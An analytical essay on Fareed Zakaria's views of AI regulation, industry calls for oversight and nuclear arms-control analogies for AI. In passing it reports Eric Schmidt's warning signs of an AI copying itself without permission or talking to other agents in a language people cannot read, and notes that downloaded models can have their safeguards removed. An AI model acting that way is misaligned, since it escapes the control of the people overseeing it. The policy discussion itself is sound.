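# Fareed Zakaria on AI regulation and international governance

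## Who Zakaria is and why he thinks AI needs rules

Fareed Zakaria, born in Mumbai in 1964, is an Indian-American journalist, political commentator and author. He earned a bachelor's degree from Yale and a doctorate in government from Harvard, and at 28 he became managing editor of *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international relations. He edited *Newsweek International* from 2000 to 2010. Since 2008 he has hosted *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (Global Public Square), CNN's weekly programme on international affairs, and he writes a weekly column for *The Washington Post*. His books include *The Future of Freedom* (2003), about countries that hold elections without protecting liberty, *The Post-American World* (2008), about the economic rise of China, India and other countries, and *Age of Revolutions* (2024), about how societies respond to rapid change.

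Zakaria comes to artificial intelligence from politics rather than computing, and he is not an obvious supporter of government control of a new industry. In Conversations with Tyler's *Fareed Zakaria on the Age of Revolutions, the Power of Ideas* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he criticised the Biden administration for trying to steer the chip industry. He said that clever political elites tend to believe they can run an economy better than the market can. Washington had bet on Intel, which had already fallen behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the chips that AI turned out to need came from Nvidia, which had designed them for video games. He still held this view two years later, when his commentary of 14 June for CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) blamed high taxes, costs and regulations for driving film work out of Los Angeles.

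Zakaria is suspicious of officials who direct industries, but he leaves room for a case for AI rules. On 1 February, CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) opened with his attack on the Trump administration's handling of business. He distinguished industrial policy with published criteria and competitive grants from a White House that summons chief executives to reward or punish them, two things that critics of the state often conflate. He was not talking about AI, but the distinction applies to it fairly easily, because he objects much more to officials' discretion than to rules that everyone can read beforehand.

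### Telling his views from his guests'

Much of what people quote as Zakaria's views on AI comes from interviews, and it is easy to credit him with things he only asked about. He states his own opinions in his columns, his books and "My Take", the opening commentary of GPS. The books probably deserve the most weight because, according to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler, he regards them, rather than the column or the programme, as his main way of putting new ideas into the world. His scripted introductions to interviews are also his own words, though he writes them to present a guest.

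Zakaria's questions are harder to use as evidence of his views. Talking about jobs on CNN in June 2026, he recalled that people had expected Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel to make accountants unnecessary. Instead, he said, the number of accountants grew because cheap spreadsheets led everyone to want more analysis. He then asked whether AI might also create demand for work nobody has thought of yet. He presented the history as fact but the parallel with AI only as a possibility, so it would be wrong to report it as his forecast. In his trailer for the CNN broadcast of 1 February, he asked whether AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task such as planning a holiday, are a disaster for privacy. He then attributed that charge to Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, so one can conclude only that he thought it worth airtime.

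A guest's answer is evidence of Zakaria's own view only when he plainly agrees with it. In the 26 October episode of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025), Zakaria told Dan Wang, who writes about China, that Wang was "absolutely right" about the trade war and added a reason of his own. In the same episode he thanked Karen Hao, who wrote a critical book on the AI industry, for "a sobering perspective", a courtesy that commits him to very little. Bianna Golodryga hosted CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) on 31 May, when the programme covered Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI, so that episode is no evidence that Zakaria shares the Pope's view.

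### Lost jobs and the backlash they bring

Zakaria himself has said more about job loss than about any other harm he connects with AI, and he worries about it for political reasons at least as much as economic ones. *Age of Revolutions: Progress and Backlash from 1600 to the Present* argues that rapid change makes societies richer but also breaks up settled ways of living, and that many of the people it unsettles turn against the political order that let it happen. Vox connects AI to this argument in its summary of *Fareed Zakaria on our revolutionary moment*, a podcast interview about the book. The summary, which is in Vox's words rather than Zakaria's, describes AI and the worldwide backlash against liberal democracy as converging and upending political orders.

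He explained how the backlash works in his October 2025 commentary on CNN, using a 2023 study by Sung In Kim and Peter Hall. People can see unfairness as personal (my job, my income, my future) or as social (society treats others badly). People with personal grievances tend to favor right-wing populists, who tell them that elites and outsiders have betrayed them, while those with social grievances tend to favor left-wing populists, who promise redistribution. Zakaria then listed the shocks that in his view produce personal grievances: deindustrialization, automation, migration and secularization. Workers fear that something or someone will replace them, and the fear turns to anger. He did not mention AI in that commentary, but AI is now the most talked-about means of automation, so his argument readily extends to it.

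If he is right about this, unemployment figures are a poor guide to the danger, since fear of being replaced can do political damage before many people have lost their jobs. He introduced the June 2026 discussion on CNN by contrasting that fear with the unemployment rate. A Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that more than half of Americans thought AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, but unemployment in May was 4.3 percent, below the historic average of 5.66 percent. His guest Molly Kinder, until recently a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, predicted a "messy middle", possibly decades long, in which AI displaces particular groups of office workers while total employment holds up. She expected a reaction like the one that followed the loss of factory jobs.

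Zakaria came close to the same position on 16 August, when CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) devoted two interviews to AI and work. He told viewers that mass layoffs were "fears for now", then asked what would happen if those fears came true. He asserted that the last great transformation, through globalization, technology and the internet, had left parts of the country behind and caused a big backlash. His book makes the same argument at greater length.

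One of the August guests, Asutosh Padhi, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, gave Zakaria some reason to doubt that the pattern will repeat quickly. Padhi said that about 88 percent of American companies had adopted AI but that it had made a really meaningful difference at only about 6 percent. He estimated that electricity took 75 years to bring broad gains in productivity, computers 50, and mobile phones and the internet 25. In software, where adoption had gone furthest, entry-level openings had fallen while the total number of jobs still rose. The pace matters for Zakaria's thesis because a change that takes decades gives schools and welfare systems some chance to adjust. But the delay shortened with each technology Padhi listed, and Zakaria was struck by how fast consumers had taken up AI.

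### Misuse, loss of control and the race to build

The public argument about AI rules in 2023 was mostly about larger dangers than unemployment. One is deliberate misuse, such as using an AI system to write malicious software or plan an attack. Another is loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people running it. Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which a few companies build at very high cost. The most extreme danger is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Leading researchers and executives signed a warning about extinction in May 2023.

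Zakaria has interviewed people who stress these dangers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He has said much less about them himself. In his recent broadcasts, he came closest in October 2025, when he previewed a CNN segment on AI by asking whether the industry was getting out of control "before its product even becomes smarter than us." The wording suggests that he takes the prospect of machines outthinking people seriously, but he was asking whether the industry, rather than the technology, was out of control. He had just cited *Financial Times* figures according to which AI accounted for 40 percent of American economic growth and 80 percent of stock market gains that year.

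In his interview with Hao, Zakaria described artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI as smart as humans, as the holy grail of the tech elite, and asked whether the race for it made sense. He suggested that it might basically be a contest among a few ambitious and egotistical men, and observed that the Trump administration was "not particularly regulating or restraining them". His next question was about money rather than regulation. He asked whether this could go on, since the companies would at some point have to show a return on their investment. Hao answered that the boom was a bubble. Earlier she had talked at length about its environmental harm, citing the 35 methane turbines that power Elon Musk's supercomputer in Memphis. Zakaria portrays firms that nobody restrains, racing towards a goal none of them can justify very clearly, which is a reason for public oversight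 whether or not AI ever escapes human control. He offered nothing of his own on deliberate misuse in that discussion or in the ones on jobs.

### Truth, politics and what is human

Zakaria thinks truth and democratic politics are both in trouble, but the evidence that he sees AI as a threat to them is mixed. In the October commentary on CNN, he said that democracies had entered a "post referee age", in which citizens no longer believe that courts, media and universities are impartial, and truth becomes tribal. He blamed a long campaign on the American right to discredit institutions, and the sense of personal unfairness described above. He mentioned AI only in passing, ten months later, when he said on CNN in August 2026 that the world had learned to treat President Trump's online announcements as a mix of fact and fiction, like some of the AI-generated videos Trump posts. In this joke at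 Trump's expense, Zakaria took for granted that synthetic video already confuses public life, but he didn't name AI as the main cause.

Zakaria, in *AI nemusí být zlá. Co když bude nelidská?*, a 2026 column that the Czech weekly *Respekt* published, raises a different kind of worry. The title means roughly "AI need not be evil. What if it is inhuman?", and the line beneath it declares that our debates about AI safety miss the heart of the matter. Between them the two lines give the argument in outline:

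1. Debates about AI safety treat evil as the danger.
2. AI could turn out not to be evil.
3. It could still be inhuman.
4. A debate that asks only about evil therefore passes over the thing that matters most.

The title's meaning depends on the word "inhuman". The Czech word, *nelidská*, can mean cruel, as "inhuman" can in English, but the title has just ruled out evil, so the sense must be closer to "not like us" or "without what makes us human". The trouble could then lie either in the machine, whose workings are alien to human judgment and feeling even when it does as it is told, or in its effect on people, who hand over to it the activities in which they used to recognise themselves.

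Zakaria's questions on television fit the second reading better. On CNN in August, he asked Padhi what human beings were going to do, and which human skill would be most valuable once AI could do so much of the analysis "that we used to do so well". Padhi answered judgment and trust, which Zakaria called "very well put". The compliment is weak evidence, but the word "we" is stronger evidence because Zakaria analyses for a living and wrote *In Defense of a Liberal Education* (2015).

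The fourth step is open to a fair objection. Many people who work on AI safety worry about a system that competently pursues a badly chosen goal without malice, which is already a fear of something inhuman rather than evil. The charge of missing the point is much weaker against them. It applies better to the public debate, where fears of malevolent machines and malevolent users do tend to crowd out questions about what purpose people will have.

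### Which of these harms a law could reach

Misuse and loss of control are the easiest risks to turn into legal duties, because only a handful of companies make frontier models. A regulator can require them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft and report accidents. Whether the tests are good enough is a technical question, but the regulator knows which companies are responsible for running them. The problems Hao and Whittaker raised can also be turned into duties, since governments already license power plants and protect personal data.

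The law can reduce the harm to workers who lose jobs to AI, but it is hard to see how it could forbid the cause without forbidding useful software. On CNN in August, Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, offered remedies. She had raised $600 million to test measures such as wage insurance, which helps workers move from one job to another. Zakaria asked how she would win over Republican states and did not say whether he favoured the scheme. These measures are changes to social insurance, which a country could adopt without an AI regulator.

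Damage to truth is harder for him to address with rules. The usual proposals are labels on synthetic media, disclosure by companies and bans on certain deceptive content. But in the October 2025 commentary on CNN, he argued that more transparency can feed cynicism by making bias easier to see, and that no technocratic reform will restore trust. Later in the same programme he criticised Europe's speech laws as too broad, and singled out Britain's vague rules on offensive messages, which led to more than 12,000 arrests in England and Wales in 2023. These two objections probably rule out a general duty to keep AI from misleading people, but they could leave room for a narrow rule against, say, faked recordings of candidates.

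Zakaria now ranks the displacement of what is human as the most important part of the AI problem, but it is also the part that regulation does least to address. A school can require pupils to write their own essays, and a hospital can require doctors to deliver bad news in person, but no agency can order people to keep valuing human judgment when a machine supplies judgment more cheaply.

The record before 2026 is patchy, so claims about how Zakaria's views have changed need some care. A column of his from 14 April 2023 ran under the headline "TikTok is dangerously addictive. We should regulate it now", so he was already willing to see a popular digital product regulated by law. His book *Age of Revolutions* followed in March 2024. In January 2025 he likened the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to Sputnik, a comparison that frames AI as a rivalry between states. He turned to the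 industry's spending and its race in October 2025, privacy in February 2026, and jobs in June and August, and his column on inhuman AI appeared the same year. His focus has moved towards how AI affects ordinary life, though some of that shift surely reflects the news and the guests available in a given week. The column is better evidence of his priorities than the broadcasts, because in it he says outright which question he thinks other people are neglecting. The shift is not a retreat from existential risk, since he did not put that first in any of the earlier pieces either.

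## The AI industry's calls for oversight in 2023 and Zakaria's response

The companies that build frontier models began asking for government oversight in the spring of 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their calls differed a good deal, though people often treat them as a single appeal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a particular kind of law. Two weeks later he joined other executives and scientists in signing a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which didn't propose any law.

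### What the industry asked for

Altman testified before a Senate committee on 16 May 2023. Ideastream Public Media's *Congress ponders regulation of powerful emergent A.I. platforms*, an NPR item broadcast the next day, includes a recording of him saying that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He also proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NPR that licensing the training of very powerful models probably made some sense. Such a licence gives the government a veto over both OpenAI and anyone who wants to compete with it.

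In the one-sentence extinction statement, signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no agency, test or limit. Someone who feared extinction but strongly opposed licensing could sign it, and so could an executive who wanted governments to fund safety research and otherwise leave his company alone. Beyond a professed fear of extinction, a signature is therefore little evidence of which rules a person would accept.

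### Zakaria's September 2023 special

Zakaria devoted the 3 September 2023 episode of GPS on CNN to the promise and peril of AI. He read the statement aloud, said that more than 350 computer scientists and tech executives had signed it, and interviewed one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google so that he could talk freely about the risks. His other guests were Eric Schmidt, the film director James Cameron, and an artist and a curator who discussed AI art. He invited nobody then running an AI company, nobody from government and no critic of the industry.

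Schmidt said he was convinced that governments would regulate the frontier models, which by his count came from four companies. He worried more about smaller models that anyone can download, such as Llama, because he expected them to catch up with a frontier model's abilities within two or three years. Anyone who has a model's trained parameters can strip out its safeguards. This is a serious technical point, but it is also convenient for companies that keep their parameters private, since it makes their free competitors look like the greater danger. Zakaria did not raise that. He asked what the solution was, whether a kill switch would work, and whether AI could be controlled the way nuclear weapons are.

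He was just as gentle with Hinton, asking when Hinton's excitement had turned to worry and how he would describe the dangers simply. Hinton said that climate change at least has a simple solution, which oil companies find unpalatable, whereas AI has none. Zakaria asked whether engineers could put ethics into the algorithms, when he could have asked what the AI companies would find unpalatable. Viewers learned a lot about the signatories' fears but almost nothing about what they wanted governments to do.

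Before the first interview, Zakaria disclosed that he was a senior adviser at Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic initiative. The role gave him some reason to go easy on Schmidt, and the disclosure let viewers take that into account, but it doesn't show that he did go easy. He did not say whether the role was paid, Schmidt Futures is not an AI company, and Schmidt no longer ran Google. Zakaria also didn't ask Hinton about the companies' motives, and he disclosed no tie to Hinton, so the soft questions were probably just the habit of a programme that sets out to explain things. The relationship may have had more to do with the choice of Schmidt as the opening guest, but that is a guess.

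### Altman at Davos, January 2024

Four months later, Zakaria questioned Altman on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The other panelists were the heads of Salesforce, Accenture and Pfizer, and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister. CNN broadcast an edited version of Altman's part on 28 January.

Zakaria focused mainly on trust, which he said comes when people understand how a thing works. He said that AI engineers have trouble working out why their systems do what they do, and asked whether we would simply have to trust the black box. Altman replied that he couldn't inspect the synapses in Zakaria's brain either, but could ask him to explain his reasoning and judge whether it made sense. He said AI systems would be able to explain themselves in the same way.

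The reply is clever, but a plausible explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer, just as people can rationalise a decision after making it. An agency that licensed models would need to know the difference. Zakaria moved on without objecting, although the problem plainly bothers him. In September he had told Cameron that he was haunted by a passage in Schmidt and Henry Kissinger's book on AI, which says people may return to accepting answers without knowing the reasons for them. In the January broadcast he told Bill Gates he worried that AI would become "this god like or religious experience" in which one just has to have faith. Gates thought researchers would work it out.

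At Davos, Zakaria asked Hunt whether government should regulate AI so that people can trust it. Hunt wanted a "light touch", for fear of stifling a valuable industry. Altman was on the same stage, eight months after he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but Zakaria never asked him whether he still wanted one. It would have been a good question, because Altman was now describing a different route to safety, in which OpenAI would release its systems step by step so that institutions had time to figure out how to regulate them. The two ideas are compatible, since a company with a licence could also release its models gradually, but in the approach Altman described at Davos, the products come before the rules.

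Zakaria pressed Altman hardest on whether OpenAI should pay the people who wrote the material it used. *The New York Times* was suing the company at the time for using its articles. Altman said that no single source mattered much to OpenAI. Zakaria pointed out that this might be true of any one source but could not be true of all of them together. He made no comparable follow-up about oversight.

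The CNN version left out that exchange, along with two of Altman's franker remarks. Altman had told the Davos audience that he did not think current alignment techniques, the methods for making a model act as its makers intend, would work on much more powerful systems. He had also said he sympathised with people who ask why their future is in the hands of companies like his. The cuts need not have had any motive beyond length, but they made Altman seem somewhat more reassuring on television than he had been on the panel.

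### Sincere warnings or barriers to competition

Zakaria did not address in either programme whether the companies stood to gain from the rules they were asking for. Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when firms shape rules to their own advantage that were meant to restrain them. This could happen with a licensing agency. Testing and paperwork cost a start-up nearly as much as they cost a large company, so they are a much greater burden on the start-up. The officials who design the tests would also need advice from experts on frontier models, most of whom work for the companies that make them.

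The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is that the people who gave them voiced their fears before they had any market position to protect. That makes it unlikely that they made up the danger in 2023 to keep rivals out. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that DeepMind's two scientific founders had met at a safety lecture. In 2015 the first talks between Altman and Elon Musk about founding OpenAI were all about being safer than DeepMind. Anthropic then began as a splinter group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough. This history is weaker evidence of what they want now. Mallaby told Zakaria in the GPS episode of 26 April (CNN, 2026) that Musk and Altman had since become "much more opportunistic".

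Critics also charge, separately from the concern about capture, that executives praise regulation in general to avoid specific rules. A group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter, quoted in CNN's *Washington is waking up to AI's risks about three years too late* (2024), that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, has observed that companies govern themselves partly to stave off government intervention. Social media was the precedent. Senator Michael Bennet said on the podcast Technically Optimistic that he had no interest in whether Mark Zuckerberg claimed to want regulation.

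The charges of regulatory capture and stalling don't fit together well, because a company seeking capture wants a demanding law, provided it hurts rivals more, while a company that is stalling wants no law at all. One test for stalling is how a company responds when officials produce an actual rule. Mallaby told Zakaria that OpenAI had not resisted the Biden administration's executive orders on safety. That counts a little in OpenAI's favour, though an executive order is much milder than a licensing requirement.

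An executive's motives don't show whether a proposed rule is good, since an honest executive may propose a licence that ruins every competitor and a cynical one may propose a sensible safety test. An opinion writer in TIME called scepticism about the companies understandable but denied that it was a reason to leave powerful models unregulated. The writer wanted clear rules without massive compliance costs, and admitted that these would be hard to write.

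### Amodei, Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

By 2026 the argument had shifted to specific rules and who would bear the burden of them. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that government should be able to block a model's deployment if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, reports that he said this power should be narrow. Under Amodei's scheme a company could go ahead unless the government objected, whereas the licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have required permission in advance, though this difference shrinks if the assessment takes months.

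David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the idea in August as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Sacks predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not accept the same constraints. He argued that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

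Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the laws it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or spending on training fell below a certain level. Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, agreed with him on the main point, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000, and that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

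The restaurant comparison is weaker than it looks, because thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant and only a few companies can train a frontier model. But this difference also supports Amodei's case. If the need for computing power already keeps nearly everyone out, the cost of a safety assessment can't add much to the barrier, and the exemptions protect companies with less computing power. The exemptions do less for a large developer of open-weight models, which cannot recall a model or restore its safeguards once people have downloaded it. An agency that judged models by their worst possible misuse would therefore probably block open-weight models first. Amodei said he favoured rules that leave room for these models while addressing their particular risks. Doing both is hard, and the charge of regulatory capture still has some force on this point.

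In September Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, and the companies wanted government to enforce the slowdown for everyone. A suspicious reader will think the leading companies want to stop competitors from overtaking them, but a slowdown would also cost those companies money. The best-known dissenter, Jensen Huang, has interests of his own because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. His advice was "Run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. That position seems about right, and it doesn't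 depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

### Where Zakaria's own words place him

On 1 February 2026, Meredith Whittaker of Signal described on CNN how AI agents endanger privacy and urged the companies to pull back. Zakaria asked her whether this wasn't "the classic case where you need government regulation". "Of course", he added, the companies would not regulate themselves, because they were in a race and would not tie one hand behind their backs. He phrased the need for regulation as a question but stated the reason as fact. He went further than Whittaker, who called regulation "one tool". They were discussing privacy, but his reason would apply to any safeguard that slows a company down.

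Two weeks later, on 15 February, he devoted a CNN segment to Anthropic but did not ask about regulation. His guest was Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a *New Yorker* writer who had spent months visiting the company. Zakaria returned to the question of whether AI's makers understand what they have made, and Lewis-Kraus said that in many ways they don't. He explained that Anthropic tries to teach its chatbot Claude general virtues such as honesty, set out in a document it calls a constitution, instead of correcting bad answers one at a time. At Davos, Zakaria had asked Altman whether a constitution for an AI system would work, and Altman had said that the harder question was who gets to decide the values. Zakaria did not discuss with Lewis-Kraus the fact that a private company had decided Claude's values.

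He asked a version of this question in April, when Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos from the public for fear that hackers would abuse it. He told Mallaby on CNN he had read that Britain had access and Germany did not. "Should Anthropic be deciding?" he asked. "And if not them, who?" Later in the interview he said the ethical concerns of Amodei and Hassabis seemed "very genuine", but the others in the race were businessmen "in it for the money".

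Zakaria believes that two of the industry's leaders are sincere but does not believe the rest are. His remark to Whittaker implies that sincerity would not be enough, since a company that holds back alone would lose ground to its competitors. His position on regulatory capture is unclear. He did not raise it with Schmidt, Altman or Mallaby, and he could believe that Amodei means well while also thinking that the rules Amodei wants would suit Anthropic.

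## The comparison with nuclear weapons and agreement between rival powers

Guests twice compared AI with nuclear weapons in the CNN GPS special of 3 September 2023. Eric Schmidt told Zakaria that governments already notify one another before they launch a missile or a satellite, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. He expected "something similar" for the most powerful AI systems, with militaries and security agencies around the world keeping watch. Zakaria said that we had developed a framework of controls for nuclear weapons, in which the president has ultimate control through the "football", the briefcase that allows an American president to order a nuclear strike from anywhere. He asked whether there might be "a second football as it were" for AI. Schmidt neither adopted nor rejected the phrase, but said that every country would have a group monitoring the internet for dangerous systems,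 perhaps with an automated kill switch.

Zakaria's restatement changed the subject somewhat. States that distrust each other exchange launch notices (Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on them in 1988), whereas the nuclear football only concerns who within one government may give an order. He was probably thinking of a joke Schmidt had made a moment earlier about a computer with two guards. One has a machine gun to protect it, and the other's only job is to switch it off when the president says so.

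The nuclear football is a slightly misleading comparison even for domestic control of AI. It lets a president start a nuclear attack, while Schmidt's guard has to stop a system that is already running. Switching that system off could also do harm, because hospitals and banks may depend on it every minute. The guard also has to know when to act. On CNN in November 2024, Schmidt named three warning signs: a system begins to learn on its own, AI agents communicate in a language people can't read, or a system copies itself without permission. Once a system has copied itself, unplugging one computer may not stop it.

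Geoffrey Hinton was the guest who thought rival powers might agree on limits to AI. In an interview that CNN first aired in June 2023 and repeated in the September special, he said that Russia and the United States could cooperate on preventing nuclear war even during the Cold War, because such a war was clearly bad for both of them. No country wants AI to wipe it out either, he said, so "maybe you can get cooperation on that". He limited the point to the existential threat. Zakaria thanked him and ended the interview there, so the programme doesn't show whether Zakaria agreed.

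### What a bargain between rivals would need

Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2023) argued for such a bargain that October in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They started from the nuclear age's record of 78 years without a war between great powers and no use of a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. They wanted the American and Chinese leaders to begin talking about AI before each country built it into its defences. They also admitted that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them.

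Arms control means agreements between rival states to limit, disclose or inspect dangerous weapons. For the nuclear version to carry over to AI, roughly five things would have to be true:

- The rivals face a catastrophe that threatens all of them.
- Only a few parties have the technology.
- It depends on a scarce ingredient that inspectors can count.
- Each side can check that the other is keeping its word, which specialists call verification.
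- The common interest outweighs what either side hopes to gain by racing ahead.

Hinton's argument gives some support to the idea of a shared catastrophe, since an American system that escaped its makers' control would endanger China as well. But that shared danger can lead to an agreement only if both governments believe in it. The effects of an atomic bomb were clear after Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Most other dangers from AI are not shared in this way. A cyberweapon, for example, mainly hurts its target, and Hinton told Zakaria that defence departments want robots that will kill people.

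*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines whether AI as capable as humans would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more people. If it mainly armed terrorists and criminals, Washington and Beijing would have a common enemy and so a decent basis for a deal. But a deal between two governments would then cover less of the danger.

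The small number of parties seems to favor an agreement on AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a few companies build frontier models, most of them in the United States or China. Kissinger and Allison stress that governments led the development of the bomb, whereas private companies are driving AI. That difference seems less of an obstacle than it might appear, because a government can bind its own companies by law. Newcomers are a bigger obstacle because they can catch up suddenly. Few Americans expected a private Chinese company such as DeepSeek to match their best models, and no state has acquired a nuclear arsenal that abruptly.

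The concentration that makes control feasible also has critics. When Pope Leo called in May 2026 for the world to "disarm" AI, CNN covered it in an episode that Bianna Golodryga presented in Zakaria's absence. Her guest, Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, said the problem was the computing power in a few private hands, not the algorithm, and that democratic societies had to domesticate that power. He compared it with the concentration of steam power in the time of Leo XIII. As Benanti explained it, disarming AI has little to do with treaties between Washington and Beijing. Zakaria did not discuss disarmament in either of the two items he had recorded for the episode, an interview about the value of ritual and a closing talk on human intelligence drawn from his graduation speech at Bard College.

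In the closing talk, Zakaria said that training some of the most advanced AI systems takes data centres that draw hundreds of millions of watts and cover hundreds of acres. Sites that large are hard to hide from satellites, and few factories can make the specialised chips inside them. At least for training frontier models, then, AI depends on physical resources that can be counted, much as nuclear weapons depend on uranium.

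Inspectors who counted every chip in China would learn how much computing power the country had but very little about what it was for. According to an essay in Arab News on AI and arms control, the line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly straightforward, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience of policing it. By contrast, the same AI model can advance scientific research and help somebody produce something lethal.

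Opponents of AI arms control are strongest on this point. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, said that the American and Chinese governments' separate statements on AI in July 2025 both made a category error by treating AI as a class of weapons. Nuclear treaties counted and capped launchers, but a trained model has nothing similar to count. Kissinger and Allison had conceded much the same, since they thought AI was essentially conceptual and its deployment hard to observe.

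The history of biological weapons suggests that the objection is serious. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspectors, and then ran a very large secret programme. But American satellites found the illegal radar station it built at Krasnoyarsk. Training a frontier model is more like building the radar station, and running a finished one is more like keeping a germ culture. So it might be possible to enforce a limit on very large training runs but not on the use of models.

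The institute also doubts that China shares an interest in restraint. It argues that China is behind in the leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up, and that the Communist Party would make sure its own people ignored the rules. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that both countries are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. But a pause that both sides kept would keep China in second place. China would gain only if it could cheat undetected, so this objection mostly repeats the one about verification.

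How much a country would give up by slowing down depends on what wins the race. Schmidt told Zakaria in November 2024 that whoever got there first could use the lead to get further ahead, in which case no one would want to pause. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Demis Hassabis, is less sure that being first is decisive. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, he said the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a country loses fairly little by delaying frontier development for some months.

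### A model that anyone can download

Suppose the two governments did agree to keep dangerous models in secure hands, and a laboratory then published the trained parameters of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. With uranium, inspectors can check for losses because missing material leaves the owner with less than before. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's stock adds up, and it treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough to make a bomb.

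An AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal that a copy had been made. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Zakaria on CNN in July 2025 that people had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model millions of times. If DeepSeek deleted its own copy, those downloads would not be affected. People who have a copy can remove its safeguards, as Schmidt warned in 2023. They also need far fewer chips to run the model than DeepSeek needed to train it, so an inspector who watched only the giant data centres would miss them.

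It therefore matters how soon a dangerous ability, once it first appears, reaches models that anyone can download for free. In 2023 Schmidt guessed two or three years. In April 2026 Mallaby put Chinese models about six months behind American ones. Both were rough estimates given in interviews, but if Mallaby was about right, a treaty that restrained only the leading closed models would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by months rather than years.

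A rule about release would work better. Each government could test its own laboratories' models before publication and block the dangerous ones, and nobody would have to count copies. The rule would also be unusually easy to verify, since a laboratory can't publish a model in secret and the other side can download it. But discovering a breach wouldn't undo it, and the rule would be of little use without China, where by Mallaby's account all the laboratories release open-weight models.

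Mallaby made a similar point when he told Zakaria on CNN in April that open-weight models posed a global problem "a little bit like nuclear material in the 1960s". In 1968 Washington and Moscow, still bitter enemies, backed a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Mallaby said that the United States likewise had two aims, competing with China and keeping AI from terrorists and criminals, and that treating China as the villain made people forget the second. The comparison works well for motives but less well for means, because the 1968 treaty restrained states and depended on nuclear material being hard to make. Zakaria did not pursue the comparison and asked about chips instead.

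### Zakaria on rivalry with China

Zakaria has for some time been sceptical of the main American policy for staying ahead, denying China the best chips. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* (January 2025), he called the American assumption of a massive lead "hubris". In a passage quoted in CNN's *DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is More Than a Sputnik Moment* (2025), he asked whether holding China back by a year, or maybe just several months, was worth the drawbacks. He said China would retaliate by withholding materials that American industry needs, and American companies would grow lazy without their best competitors. He wondered whether Tesla would innovate at the highest level if it never faced its strongest Chinese rival. These arguments concern trade and innovation rather than safety.

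Zakaria raised the matter again with Huang in July 2025, telling him that Bill Gates thought the chip bans counterproductive and asking whether he agreed. Huang, whose company sells the chips, compared the bans to China's restrictions on rare earths, which had spurred American industry to find its own supply. Zakaria pressed him on whether Nvidia's chips would strengthen the Chinese military, and Huang answered that no army would rely on technology that a rival could cut off. At the end Huang said the world needed global standards for AI, but he didn't say what they should contain.

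In that interview, Zakaria asked Huang whether it mattered who got there first. Edison invented electricity, he said, "but the Soviet Union started to use it", and everyone would use AI too, especially now that open models existed. Huang thought it ultimately didn't matter. If AI is like electricity, there is little reason to race for it, but also little reason for arms control, since countries don't negotiate limits on generators. Zakaria made the comparison while asking a question, so it shouldn't be given too much weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the second football.

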